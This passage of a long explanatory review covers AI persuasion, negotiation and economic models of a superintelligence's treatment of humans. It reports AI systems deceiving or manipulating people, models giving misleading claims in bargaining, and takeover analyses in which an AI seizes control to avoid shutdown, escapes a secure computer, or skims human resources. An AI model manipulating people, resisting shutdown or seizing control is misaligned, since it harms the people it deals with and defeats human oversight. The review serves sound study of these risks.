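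However, it tested only single messages of about 200 words. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested conversations, using 19 models and almost 77,000 participants in Britain. A conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a written message from the same model. Using ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points because of differences in OpenAI's later training. That is more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

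Simply telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27 percent more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Giving it information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point on average. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

The 2026 results show that AI can be more persuasive than human persuaders. The earlier ceiling came from the format, since 200 words can hold only so many facts. But the results don't show that greater intelligence makes each sentence more persuasive. If it did, the slowed AI should have kept some of its lead over the debaters, but any remaining lead was probably smaller than 2 points.

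### Lies and good reputations

Costello and colleagues found little sign in average belief that true claims were easier to argue for than false ones, an advantage that would give people some protection against a persuader who wanted to mislead them. GPT-4o with its usual safeguards agreed to promote the conspiracy theory in 97 percent of conversations. It raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against it. In the experiment with the model without safeguards, people also rated the misleading AI's arguments as stronger than those of the AI arguing against the theory, and said they had heard more that was new to them.

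In the third experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments. This made its arguments against the theory only slightly less persuasive, but the average increase in belief among people who heard the case for the theory fell to 4.6 points. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model started to set out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it kept arguing for the theory, it was still about two thirds as persuasive as usual, picking suggestive facts and leaving out the context. A rule against false statements therefore reduces deception but doesn't prevent it.

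The truth did have some advantages. Changes in belief of 40 points or more were about twice as common when the model argued against the conspiracy theory. People were also much more willing to write social media posts against a theory after hearing it debunked than to promote one after hearing it defended. GPT-5.2, one of the four newer models in the last experiment, mostly refused to argue for conspiracy theories, and the people it was supposed to convince ended up believing them 14 points less.

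A listener who deals with the same adviser repeatedly can learn how reliable it is. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five reasoning questions, each with two possible answers, with an AI. For the first four, the AI argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong one every time. In one experiment, the fifth question was one that the person had already answered correctly, with about 95 percent confidence, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer. The table gives the share of people it convinced:

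| | AI right four times | AI wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| People learned the correct answer after each question | 67% | 21% |
| People never learned the correct answer | 38% | 48% |

After the AI had given four correct answers, its lie persuaded 67 percent of people to abandon something they had known. Ettinger and Jehiel had studied human liars who used the same strategy of telling the truth until a lie is useful. Without feedback, people couldn't tell that the AI's earlier answers were correct, so its record made no clear difference.

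With only two answers to choose from, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because the listener can do the opposite of what it recommends. Few people seem to have reasoned this way. In another of the experiments, 61 percent went along with an AI on a final question they were unsure about, even though they had just seen it fail four times in a row. They knew it was often wrong, but they couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or following instructions to mislead them, which is what a Bayesian listener would most need to find out.

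Jones and colleagues also compared the AI with human advisers. The AI convinced people 83 percent of the time, and the humans 65 percent. On the final question, human advisers succeeded 65 percent of the time when they argued for the truth and 33 percent when they argued against it. The AI's rates were 78 and 63 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Flattery, which the formal limits leave out, was the tactic most closely associated with success.

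### Warnings, rivals and time

Nobody has yet tested a powerful AI persuader on people who know its goal and have a strong reason to resist. Most participants in these studies were paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling a message as AI-written hasn't made it less persuasive in earlier research, but such a label doesn't reveal the speaker's goal. Researchers could measure how much knowing the goal protects people by telling participants what it is, just as the client knew her adviser's bias.

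Studies also haven't directly tested rival advisers. The closest test comes from Costello and colleagues, who misled people and then corrected them. In their first experiment, a second conversation, in which an AI rebutted the false claims, lowered belief by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. That is encouraging, but the second AI had the last word, and the researchers told participants that the first one had deceived them. In a real dispute, each side's AI can accuse the other of lying, and no neutral party tells the listener which to believe.

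The stakes were also small, since no one could lose more than £1. Simon describes a study in which conversations with AI during election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland changed people's preferences between candidates more than traditional video advertisements did. A change in stated preference is limited evidence that people would vote differently, and weaker evidence that they would hand over their savings or a password.

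The conversations were also too short to build a relationship. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, about four to ten months later, the effects of a single conversation with a stranger had shrunk substantially for both human and AI persuaders, and they could no longer detect any effect on donations. We don't know whether the effects of a hundred conversations with a trusted assistant would also fade, and many people already talk to an assistant that often.

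Simon thinks that getting people's attention and changing their views permanently are both much harder than persuading them. That is a fair objection to fears about political advertising, where a campaign has to interrupt people who would rather be left alone. The objection is weaker for an AI that people choose to consult, because they have already given it their attention.

### Could a far stronger system talk anyone into anything?

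The economist Bryan Caplan is confident that no intelligence, however great, could find ten words that would make him kill himself. He is very probably right, but a system could be dangerous with far less persuasive power than that. It might be as persuasive as a good car salesman, or as history's most charismatic leaders. A stronger system might match those leaders while persuading millions of people at once, with a different approach for each. A still stronger one might have an effect like hypnosis, which gets people to do things they would normally never do, and the extreme would be complete control over what a person does.

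In the experiments, current systems did better than skilled humans at one kind of task, changing opinions in a short exchange of text. The experiments provide almost no evidence about the higher levels, and there are good reasons to doubt that the highest is achievable. A persuader can use only the moves that a conversation allows, and even a superhuman chess engine loses with too few pieces. To control someone exactly, a persuader would need to know the state of that person's brain and find words that produce the desired one. Researchers can construct inputs that make an artificial neural network misbehave, but having a complete copy of the network helps them greatly, and nobody has a complete copy of a person. Hypnosis between humans also seems to require a willing subject.

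Even charisma may depend more on circumstances than on skill. Rasputin had great influence over the Russian imperial couple, who believed he could heal their son, but not over the men who murdered him.

People disagree about "superpersuasion" partly because they define it differently. Those who include bribery and blackmail find it easy to believe in, while those who think only of talking often don't. Bribes and threats work through payoffs and leverage, which bargaining theory already covers. The theory has more trouble with a cult leader who seems to change what followers want. None of the experiments clearly shows an AI doing this. The fundraising AI, for example, had instructions to explain what a donation achieves, which could sway someone who already cared about children.

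Training may also improve persuasion less than it improves mathematics. Humans have been persuading each other for as long as they have had language, so evolution may have left less room for improvement. Developers also can't check quickly whether an argument has worked, as they can with a proof. But training can make models more persuasive. The 2025 *Levers* study used more than 56,000 conversations to train a model that predicted which of at least 12 draft replies would be most convincing. Choosing replies this way made openly available models 2.3 points more persuasive, and one small enough to run on a laptop became as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. Leading commercial models gained less than 1 point.

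People who expect superpersuasion reply that it takes no new kind of skill. Some salespeople, politicians and preachers have an extraordinary effect on certain listeners and none on others. A system that combined their abilities, and used the right one on each person, would persuade far more people than any of them could. This argument is hard to dismiss because people already have each of these abilities. But it assumes that people differ greatly in what persuades them and that the system can tell what will work on each person. The tiny benefit from personalisation is only weak evidence against these assumptions, because the models in those tests had little information beyond people's attitudes and a few facts such as their age and party.

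A system might not need to be much more persuasive than a human if it could try often enough. Suppose each person it talks to has a 1 in 1,000 chance of agreeing to some harmful request. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one person agrees is about 63 percent when it asks 1,000 people and over 99 percent when it asks 5,000. It could also start with the people who seem easiest to influence. In the conspiracy experiments, the most movable quarter of participants shifted more than twice as far as the least movable.

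Someone who turns down a strange request may warn others, making the next person harder to convince. How far repetition helps also depends on what the persuader needs. An AI trying to win an election has to persuade a great many people, probably against opponents with equally good AI, while one trying to get out of a secure computer may need to persuade only one person. If the request requires two people who decide independently, the chance of persuading any given pair is one in a million, and asking 1,000 pairs has only about a one in 1,000 chance of success.

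## Do more capable negotiators get better deals?

A skilled negotiator can claim a larger share of a fixed total or find a deal that makes the total larger. Suppose an employer and a recruit are negotiating her moving expenses and start date. Getting their way on expenses is worth 10 points to the recruit and 4 to the employer, and getting their way on the start date is worth 4 to the recruit and 10 to the employer. If they meet halfway on both, each gets 7. If each gives way on the issue that matters less to them, each gets 10.

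Intelligence seems to help people mainly with finding trades like this one. When AI agents of unequal ability bargain, the stronger one usually also gets the better price.

### Intelligence and human negotiators

In a meta-analysis, *On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence*, Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein (2013) found that cognitive ability, emotional intelligence and many personality traits all helped to predict negotiation outcomes. These outcomes included each negotiator's own earnings, the pair's joint earnings and how satisfied the two felt. Some of the links were stronger in field data than in laboratory studies. The researchers concluded that most of their field had been wrong for decades to believe that a negotiator's personal characteristics hardly affected the result.

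Intelligence is most clearly linked to joint gains. In *Bargainer Characteristics in Distributive and Integrative Negotiation* (1998), Barry and Friedman ran two sets of simulated negotiations with management students. Cognitive ability made no difference when the two sides could only haggle over a fixed amount, but greater ability was associated with markedly higher joint gains when they could find trades that suited both.

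Hillary Elfenbein and her colleagues had nearly 150 MBA students negotiate with several partners each. According to the Harvard Program on Negotiation's *In Negotiation, How Much Do Personality and Other Individual Differences Matter?*, consistent differences between individuals accounted for 46 percent of the variation in scores. Some students were therefore reliably better negotiators than others, but intelligence doesn't explain why. The program's *Conflict Management and Negotiation* reports that highly intelligent students created more value than others but claimed slightly less of it, so their own results were no better overall.

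Schlegel, Mehu and colleagues (2017), in *Sense and sensibility*, paid 130 people partly according to how well they negotiated a job contract. The contract had eight issues, and on four of them both sides could gain by trading concessions. Intelligence was unrelated to what the negotiators earned, separately or together. Four earlier studies had linked it to higher joint gains, but the effects were small, and 65 pairs are too few to detect a small effect reliably. Pairs who were good at recognising emotions earned more, but a negotiator with this skill mainly raised the other side's earnings.

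Most of these negotiators were students, so the gaps in ability were probably narrow. Even so, the pattern points to something that Nash's bargaining theory leaves out. His solution picks one deal from a known set of possible deals, so it doesn't cover discovering that one side cares more about the start date and the other about the expenses. A negotiator who discovers this increases the surplus but has no obvious way to keep all of the increase.

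### Intelligence in repeated games

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, studied what happens when people of similar intelligence deal with each other repeatedly. University students first took a reasoning test. Two days later, the higher and lower scorers played a prisoner's dilemma for money in separate sessions, without knowing how the researchers had divided them. Each player got 48 units if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the other got 12. After each round, partners had a 75 percent chance of playing another together; otherwise, everyone got a new partner.

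At first, the two groups cooperated about equally often. By the end, the higher-scoring group was cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time and the other group about 40 percent. Proto and colleagues trace much of the gap to lower scorers being more likely to defect after a round in which both players had cooperated. This was a mistake because it gained them 2 units immediately but put 23 units a round at risk. In games where a player had nothing to gain in the short term by breaking an arrangement, the groups kept to it equally well.

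The higher scorers' cooperation depended on how likely the game was to continue, so they weren't simply nicer. When Proto and colleagues cut the chance of another round from 75 to 50 percent, cooperation was low in both groups, apart from one session of higher scorers. Suppose a player can either always defect or cooperate until the partner defects. With a 75 percent chance of another round, cooperating earns more if over 16 percent of partners do the same. With a 50 percent chance, that threshold rises to 38 percent.

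In other sessions, the researchers mixed people of all abilities. The higher-scoring half cooperated more and earned more, but cooperation rose in both halves and their earnings converged towards the end. Proto and colleagues take this as evidence that the more intelligent players weren't exploiting the others. Someone with a given test score also earned about 3 units less per round in a session of lower scorers than in a mixed one.

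Lasting cooperation and constant defection can both be equilibria in repeated games. Intelligence helped these groups reach and maintain cooperation, the better equilibrium, but it didn't change the rules of the game.

The results are less encouraging when players know who is more intelligent. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that telling players this reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because the more intelligent players had less trust in less able partners. In a game like the café example, when the two meeting places differed only slightly in value, the more intelligent players tried to force their own favourite and the pairs coordinated less well. An AI system that everyone knows to be superhuman could cause the same problem, although in these experiments it was the more intelligent player who became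 less cooperative.

### Strong agents against weak ones

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models buy and sell electronics, vehicles and property. The oldest was GPT-3.5, from 2022. GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and two sizes of Qwen2.5 came out in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini followed in the first half of 2025. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer had a budget and instructions to get the lowest price it could.

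To measure the cost of having a weaker agent, the researchers used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and compared 39 purchases that every pairing had completed:

| Buyer | Seller | Average discount from retail | Average price compared with two strong agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | the same |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2.1% higher |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1.1% higher |
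| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14.1% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 6.9% lower |

Weak sellers lost much more than weak buyers. One likely reason is that the retail price limits a buyer's losses. Two strong agents settled about 6 percent below retail, so a weak buyer who paid full retail would lose only that discount, while a weak seller could lose the whole profit. The last column also understates sellers' losses because it compares prices, not profits. If a seller's costs are 80 percent of the price, a 14 percent price cut eliminates 70 percent of the profit.

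Several of the losses came from mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B went over its budget about 12 percent of the time as a buyer and sold below cost about 8 percent of the time as a seller. Some buyers told the seller how much they could spend and then accepted a price above retail. Buyers with larger budgets also bargained less hard, and the average discount was almost 9 percentage points smaller at the highest budgets than at the lowest.

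Hard bargaining also had a drawback. The model o3 got the best prices as both buyer and seller but closed relatively few deals. GPT-4.1 balanced price and number of deals better, and made the largest total profit as a seller, about 13 times as much as GPT-3.5.

Standard theory can explain all of this. An agent that sells below cost isn't playing a best response, and a stronger opponent profits from the mistake, just as a chess engine takes advantage of a blunder.

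### Losing without noticing

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents of unequal capability by having them trade real people's belongings. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees each got $100 to spend and told a Claude model what they wanted to sell and buy. Their agents then traded with one another in an online marketplace, and no human approved individual deals. Afterwards, the employees exchanged the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

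Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel and used only one for the real exchange. In two versions, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model, released in November 2025. In the other two, each person had a 50 percent chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5 instead, a smaller model from October 2025.

For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was roughly 12 or 13 percent of the average price, which was about $20. An Opus seller facing a Haiku buyer would get about $5 more than a Haiku seller facing an Opus buyer. In one case, the same buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

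Besides getting more from each sale, Opus users completed about two more deals each, a large difference in a market where the average person took part in about five. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices set by people who gave that instruction.

The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals at 4.06 and Opus's at 4.05. Anthropic also asked participants to rank the results of all four versions. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their result with Opus and 11 preferred their result with Haiku.

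A split of 17 to 11 could easily be chance, but it is also what one would expect if about 20 percent of people could tell the difference and the rest chose at random. The participants were volunteers dealing with colleagues over small sums, and they might look more closely if they were selling a house. But they could also compare the results side by side. In a real market, someone who sells a bike for $38 can't see that another agent would have got $65.

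Simple bargaining models leave this problem out because in them the party who bargains also bears the loss. If customers can't tell a good agent from a bad one, they have no reason to switch, and competition between agents may do little to close the gap.

### The same total by different routes

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of players in a trading game: 216 people, two language models from May 2024 (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro), and Bayesian agents, which were programs written specially for the game. Each game had three players, who each started with ten chips of every colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone. For each of the other colours, each player had a private value, equally likely to be anything from 10 cents to $1. The players took turns to propose trades, with nine proposals in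 all.

A Bayesian agent worked out what the chips might be worth to the other players and proposed the trade with the highest expected gain. It then ruled out any values that didn't fit their responses. This method favors aggressive offers. Suppose a player values a blue chip at 20 cents and can offer it to two others whose values are unknown. If the player asks for 30 cents, someone will accept 95 percent of the time, for an average gain of 9.5 cents. If the player asks for 65 cents, someone will accept only about 63 percent of the time, but the average gain is 28 cents.

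The Bayesian agents realised 74 to 80 percent of the possible gains, depending on the number of chip colours. With three colours, GPT-4o realised 62 percent and people 59 percent, but they traded differently. People tended to offer one chip for one chip, and some said afterwards that they had tried to be fair. GPT-4o offered more than it asked for, sometimes as many as five chips for one, and the other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse than both, at 42 to 45 percent.

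These percentages are totals for a whole group, and each kind of player traded only with its own kind, so the results show that the Bayesian agents created the most value together. They don't show that these agents could take the most from people or from GPT-4o. The agents' method assumed that other players would accept any trade that left those players better off. This was true of the other Bayesian agents, but people often refuse offers they consider unfair, as in the ultimatum game. GPT-4o's generosity was fairly harmless among copies of itself, but a more aggressive opponent could exploit it.

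### Advantages that go unused

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, studied how people and models make concessions. A seller would accept at least $225,000 for a house, a buyer would pay at most $235,000, and neither knew the other's limit. People usually settled at about $230,000. Copies of GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) and of GPT-4.1-mini (April 2025) usually settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer all the gains. Two other models from April 2025, o4-mini and GPT-4.1-nano, settled at about $226,000 and $228,500. The sellers often revealed their minimum price early, against their instructions.

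To describe the path of the offers, Shah and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each side's bids:

offer in round x = d + b × tanh(ax − c)

Here d is the midpoint of the range of offers, b is half the width of that range, c shifts the curve in time, and a sets how fast the concessions come. The fastest part lasts about 1.32/a rounds. People mostly held firm, made their concessions in a short burst, and then held firm again. The models playing buyers conceded more evenly. But the final prices are better evidence than these curves, because the average negotiation had only five or six rounds, and a curve with four adjustable numbers can fit almost any series that short.

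The researchers then told the models that one side was in a strong position, with a good alternative and plenty of time, or a weak one, with a poor alternative and little time. In theory, a seller with a better alternative should get a higher price, but that didn't happen with these models. Strong and weak sellers got the same median price with GPT-4.1-mini ($232,500) and with GPT-4.1-nano ($235,000). With o4-mini, the strong seller got about $226,000, less than the weak seller's $235,000.

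Shah and colleagues also conclude that better models don't negotiate better, but their experiment can't show this. Each model bargained only with a copy of itself, so a low price could mean a strong buyer or a weak seller. When Zhu and colleagues had Qwen2.5 models of six different sizes play each other, the larger ones got better deals in both roles.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) found that models can also fail to use an information advantage. Copies of the same model bargained over cheap goods such as rice and soap. They followed the rules of the game of sealed prices, except that the two sides had up to six rounds and could send a message with each price. For rice, the seller's minimum was between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's maximum between $2.10 and $3.00, so there was always a price both could accept. In some negotiations both sides knew both limits,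 and in others one side knew only the range for the other's limit.

The researchers tested GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and four models from the first half of 2026. When both sides knew everything, they split the gains roughly equally. When only one side did, the side that knew less got more:

| Model | Share of gains for a buyer who knows less | Share of gains for a seller who knows less |
|---|---|---|
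| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% |

The advantage that ignorance can give in theory, as in Chicken, doesn't explain these results. At least 97 percent of the negotiations ended in a deal, so even a rice seller with a minimum close to $2.10 must nearly always have made a sale, at about $2.10. A seller with a lower minimum could have got the same price by behaving the same way. So in equilibrium, informed sellers should have received at least about half of the gains on average. They received 28 to 42 percent, so the models weren't playing any equilibrium of this game.

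The informed side did try to mislead the other. GPT-5.2 rated its honesty on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against its own interest), where 2 meant withholding information without lying. The informed models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, close to the score for claims that are technically true but misleading. In one negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller with a minimum of $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price. On a similar scale for credulity, the uninformed side scored between 2.2 and 2.7, slightly more trusting than neutral. GPT-5.2 was also one of the models tested, so small differences between models mean little.

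Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the misleading claims weren't convincing enough to move the price, while the uninformed side's extreme opening offer did. An opening offer contains no claim for the other side to doubt. It's also possible that the informed side aimed for an even split because it knew exactly where that was, while the uninformed side kept pushing for more. The informed side also knew exactly how much it would lose if the talks failed. A person might make the same mistakes, but an ideal bargainer would have used the information to hold out.

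### Training agents for profit

These failures may not last, because developers can train models to bargain. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model from April 2025, rewarding it only for its own share of the gains. When they trained it as a buyer who knew both sides' limits, the price moved in its favour by about 45 percent of the available gains. Training it as a seller moved the price in its favour by 35 to 47 percent, depending on the method. In one version, the average price was above the most the untrained buyer should have paid.

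The trained models also became less honest, although the training did not reward deception. The informed buyer's honesty score fell by 0.35 points, and the informed seller's by up to 0.72. In one example, the model's messages stayed as bland as before training, and it got a better price simply by making more extreme offers.

Training also changed the two sides' combined gains. When the researchers trained one model to play both roles against itself, prices shifted in the seller's favour and fewer negotiations ended in a deal. When one side knew more than the other, the two together lost up to 14 percent of the available gains compared with the untrained model. Each side had learned to claim more, like the calculating traders in the game of sealed prices, and some worthwhile deals again fell through.

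## What happens when the stronger side stops needing the weaker?

In all these negotiations, each side had something the other wanted. A superintelligence might eventually produce everything it needs without people, and would then gain nothing by trading with them. Thompson and Aydin Mohseni have each recently used ordinary economic theory to model how people would fare as that point approached. Thompson concludes that even a superintelligence with no concern for people would usually have good reason not to take everything they own. Mohseni, in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, concludes that once people have lost their leverage, they will stay as well off as they were before AI only if the AI cares about them.

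### Four restraints on a superintelligent thief

Thompson imagines a superintelligence that cares only about making paperclips. It needs zinc that people own, which it can either buy or steal. Thompson then weakens the people's position one step at a time.

At first, a government can still punish theft, but it will do so only if punishment costs less than accepting the loss. Suppose a theft would cost the owners 10. If they can take the zinc back and cut off the AI's electricity at a cost of 6, the AI expects punishment and buys the zinc instead. If punishment would cost 15, the AI expects them to do nothing, and it steals.

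In the second case, no government can touch the AI, but it has equally strong rivals that control other territories. People can move part of their production to a rival who takes less. Suppose that stealing everything gets the AI 10 this year and only 2 in each later year, because people leave. Thompson's alternative is "skimming", which means taking little enough that people stay. Say this gets the AI 6 every year. Let δ be the value it places on a payoff next year, compared with the same payoff now. Skimming is at least as good as stealing when

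6/(1 − δ) ≥ 10 + 2δ/(1 − δ),

which means whenever δ is at least 1/2.

The third AI has no rivals, so people have nowhere to go. But the same calculation applies, because people who lose everything have no reason to produce much the next year. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson's work on autocrats, who have a stake in what their subjects produce. A patient AI would tax people instead of robbing them, and it might bind itself to a fixed tax rate if that encouraged them to produce more. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. He warns against a proposal by some safety researchers to give AI systems only short-term goals. Such systems might have less interest in seizing power, but a powerful one would also have less reason to leave people anything.

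In Thompson's last case, the AI gets only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many AIs have insecure claims to the same people. If people stockpile zinc to sell, the AI will steal all of it. So they produce only enough for themselves and offer to make more if the AI pays in advance. Suppose the deal is worth 8 to the AI on delivery, and it could gain 6 now by ignoring people and doing something else. It pays in advance if δ is at least 3/4. Stealing the little that people have would gain it less than either trading with them or ignoring them. Thompson adapted this case from a study of bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

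He concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions at once: people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient.

But avoiding the worst outcome is a low standard. People who are skimmed or taxed get nothing in return, and they would be better off if the AI had never existed. Thompson says the same logic would apply to slavery, where an owner would provide food, healthcare and education as long as these raise output. Mohseni asks whether people end up at least as well off as they were before AI, and Thompson's second and third cases fail that standard. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two models comes from this difference in standards.

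### What does patience protect?

Patience can also make an AI more dangerous if people can still switch it off. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that earns one unit of reward at each step and has a 1 percent chance per step of being shut down permanently, unless it has already taken control. If the AI values each step's reward at 99 percent of the previous step's, cooperating is worth about 50 units to it. Taking control is worth 99 units minus the cost of doing so, so the AI takes control if that cost is below about 49 units. An AI that values each step's reward at half of the previous step's wouldn't take control even if doing so cost nothing.

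These figures probably overstate the temptation, because Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. But the argument still exposes a gap in Thompson's. In Thompson's model, patience protects people only when the AI already faces no risk of punishment or shutdown. A patient AI that people could still punish might first remove their power to do so and then tax them.

A second weak point in the argument about taxation is how much the AI can get after it has taken everything. In the example, that was 2 a year. Suppose the AI could use the land and power stations it had seized to run its own mines, and got 7 a year from them. Then stealing would bring in 10 the first year and 7 every year after, which beats a tax of 6 however patient the AI is. Thompson excludes this by assuming that theft always reduces later income below what the tax would have brought in. He justifies the assumption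 by comparative advantage. A superintelligence might be better than people at producing zinc, but it could have more valuable things to do, such as interstellar engineering, and would gain by leaving the zinc to people.

That explains why human work might keep some value, but not why it would be worth more than the land, energy and materials that people use up. Mohseni's model centres on this comparison.

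### When is exchange enough?

In Mohseni's model, people and an AI divide a fixed pool of resources. Four quantities, each running from 0 to 1, describe their relationship:

- Independence is the fraction of its full productivity that the AI would keep without people. At 0 it can produce nothing without them, and at 1 it doesn't need them at all.
- The cost of conflict is the fraction of their earlier standard of living that people would lose if the two sides failed to agree.
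- Bargaining power is the AI's weight in the Nash solution.
- Alignment is the weight that the AI gives to human welfare, as opposed to its own goal.

A fifth quantity, capability, is the amount the AI achieves towards its goal with each unit of resources, and it has no upper limit.

AI also makes resources more productive in human hands, so people can reach their old standard of living with less. If their productivity rises fivefold, they need a fifth of the pool. Suppose the AI has no concern for them. It will leave them a fifth only if it achieves more with people's help and four fifths of the resources than it would alone with everything:

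| Independence | Capability | AI's output alone | AI's output if people get a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| 0.7 | 1,000 | 700 | 800 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 900 | 800 |

The arrangement can benefit both sides only if independence is below 0.8. In general, the AI's dependence (1 minus its independence) must be greater than both the share that people need and the share that keeps them able to work. Capability multiplies both outputs equally, so it doesn't affect this condition. An immensely capable AI that can't run without human labour and human-built chips has more reason to treat people well than a modestly capable one that can. Mohseni therefore recommends tracking how far AI systems depend on people, as well as how capable they are.

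Comparative advantage doesn't change this result, because it means only that independence is below 1. If people added 5 percent to the AI's output but needed 20 percent of the resources, the AI would do better without them. Horses can still pull carts, but the United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

Competition between AIs, which protected people in Thompson's second case, has the same limit. Rival AIs would bid for human partners, but none would offer them a larger share than they were worth. At an independence of 0.9, that limit is a tenth of the resources, or half of what people need in this example.

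An AI that depends heavily on people might still leave them worse off than before. If it has nearly all the bargaining power, it gives them only what they would get without a deal or what keeps them working, whichever is more. Suppose failing to reach a deal would leave people with half their earlier standard of living, and they could keep working on less than that. They would then get half, even if the AI could produce nothing without them. Mohseni solved the model for more than 16,000 combinations of parameters. A mutually beneficial division existed in 62 percent of them, but bargaining with an AI that had no concern for people produced one in only 37 percent. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges he chose and don't estimate how likely either outcome is.

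People also have leverage if they can do damage. An AI that doesn't need people would still leave them a fifth of the resources if they could otherwise destroy more than a fifth of its output. This protection weakens as the AI becomes more capable, because the same damage becomes a smaller share of its output. People who can destroy 3 units threaten 30 percent of the output of an AI with capability 10, but only 0.3 percent at capability 1,000.

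Leverage may also belong to only a few people. If several groups can supply the same thing, the AI can play them off against each other until each gets no more than it would have without a deal. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5 percent of the population controls something the AI depends on, such as computing. That group stays above its old standard until independence passes 0.92, even if the AI has no concern for anyone. At an independence of 0.5, the rest of the population already needs an alignment of at least 0.81. The gap comes from Mohseni's assumptions that everyone else has less bargaining power and more to lose in a conflict, but both seem reasonable for people the AI could easily replace. Government control of chips and data centres would therefore give leverage to whoever exercised that control, but wouldn't necessarily protect everyone else.

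### How much would the AI have to care?

Once the AI is fully independent and people can't harm it, exchange gives it no reason to leave them anything. Mohseni then calculates how much it would have to care. He measures human welfare on a scale where the standard of living before AI is about 0.632. At capability κ, leaving people a fifth of the resources costs the AI 0.2κ of its own goal. If α is its alignment, it is willing to do this only if

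α × 0.632 > (1 − α) × 0.2κ.

| Capability | Alignment must be at least |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 |

As capability grows, the minimum approaches 1 whatever units one uses to measure each side's welfare. At 1, the AI would care about nothing except people. The individual figures do depend on the units, so they mean little. The minimum also holds however the two sides bargain, because it follows from the AI's willingness to give up the resources at all.

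This result depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals, which is that as the AI becomes more capable, the value it places on an extra unit of resources grows without limit relative to the value people place on it. An AI that wanted to fill the universe with paperclips would fit this premise, but one that wanted a million paperclips, or that valued each additional one less, might not. Mohseni also solved the model for goals whose value doesn't grow with capability. In the cases where independence, the AI's bargaining power and people's losses from conflict were all high, the median alignment required fell from 0.98 to 0.51.

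Economic growth could have a similar effect by greatly reducing the resources needed to support each person. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, a capability of 10 and a fivefold rise in human productivity require an alignment of 0.84. Raising only capability to 1,000 increases the required alignment to 0.998. But if human productivity also rises another hundredfold, so that people need only a five-hundredth of the original resources, the required alignment returns to 0.84. Mohseni replies that technology can reduce people's need for land, food and energy only up to a point, while pursuing an open-ended goal can use any amount of them.

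Mohseni's most important assumption is that AI will have insatiable goals. He also assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it will become more independent, gain bargaining power and become harder to hurt. All of these are assumptions about what developers will build. Independence would require AI that can do all human work and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing. Mohseni accepts that AI might never become fully independent if the economy keeps creating new tasks for people.

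### Would an independent AI leave people alone?

An AI that needs nothing from people may have no reason to bother them. In *Consider granting AIs freedom* and the discussion that follows it, Matthew Barnett (2024) argues that as people become less important to the economy, harming them becomes easier but also less useful. He compares them to hunter-gatherers today, who rarely stand in the way of what other people want. If hunter-gatherers instead ran the world's major governments, people who disliked their policies would have a reason to fight them.

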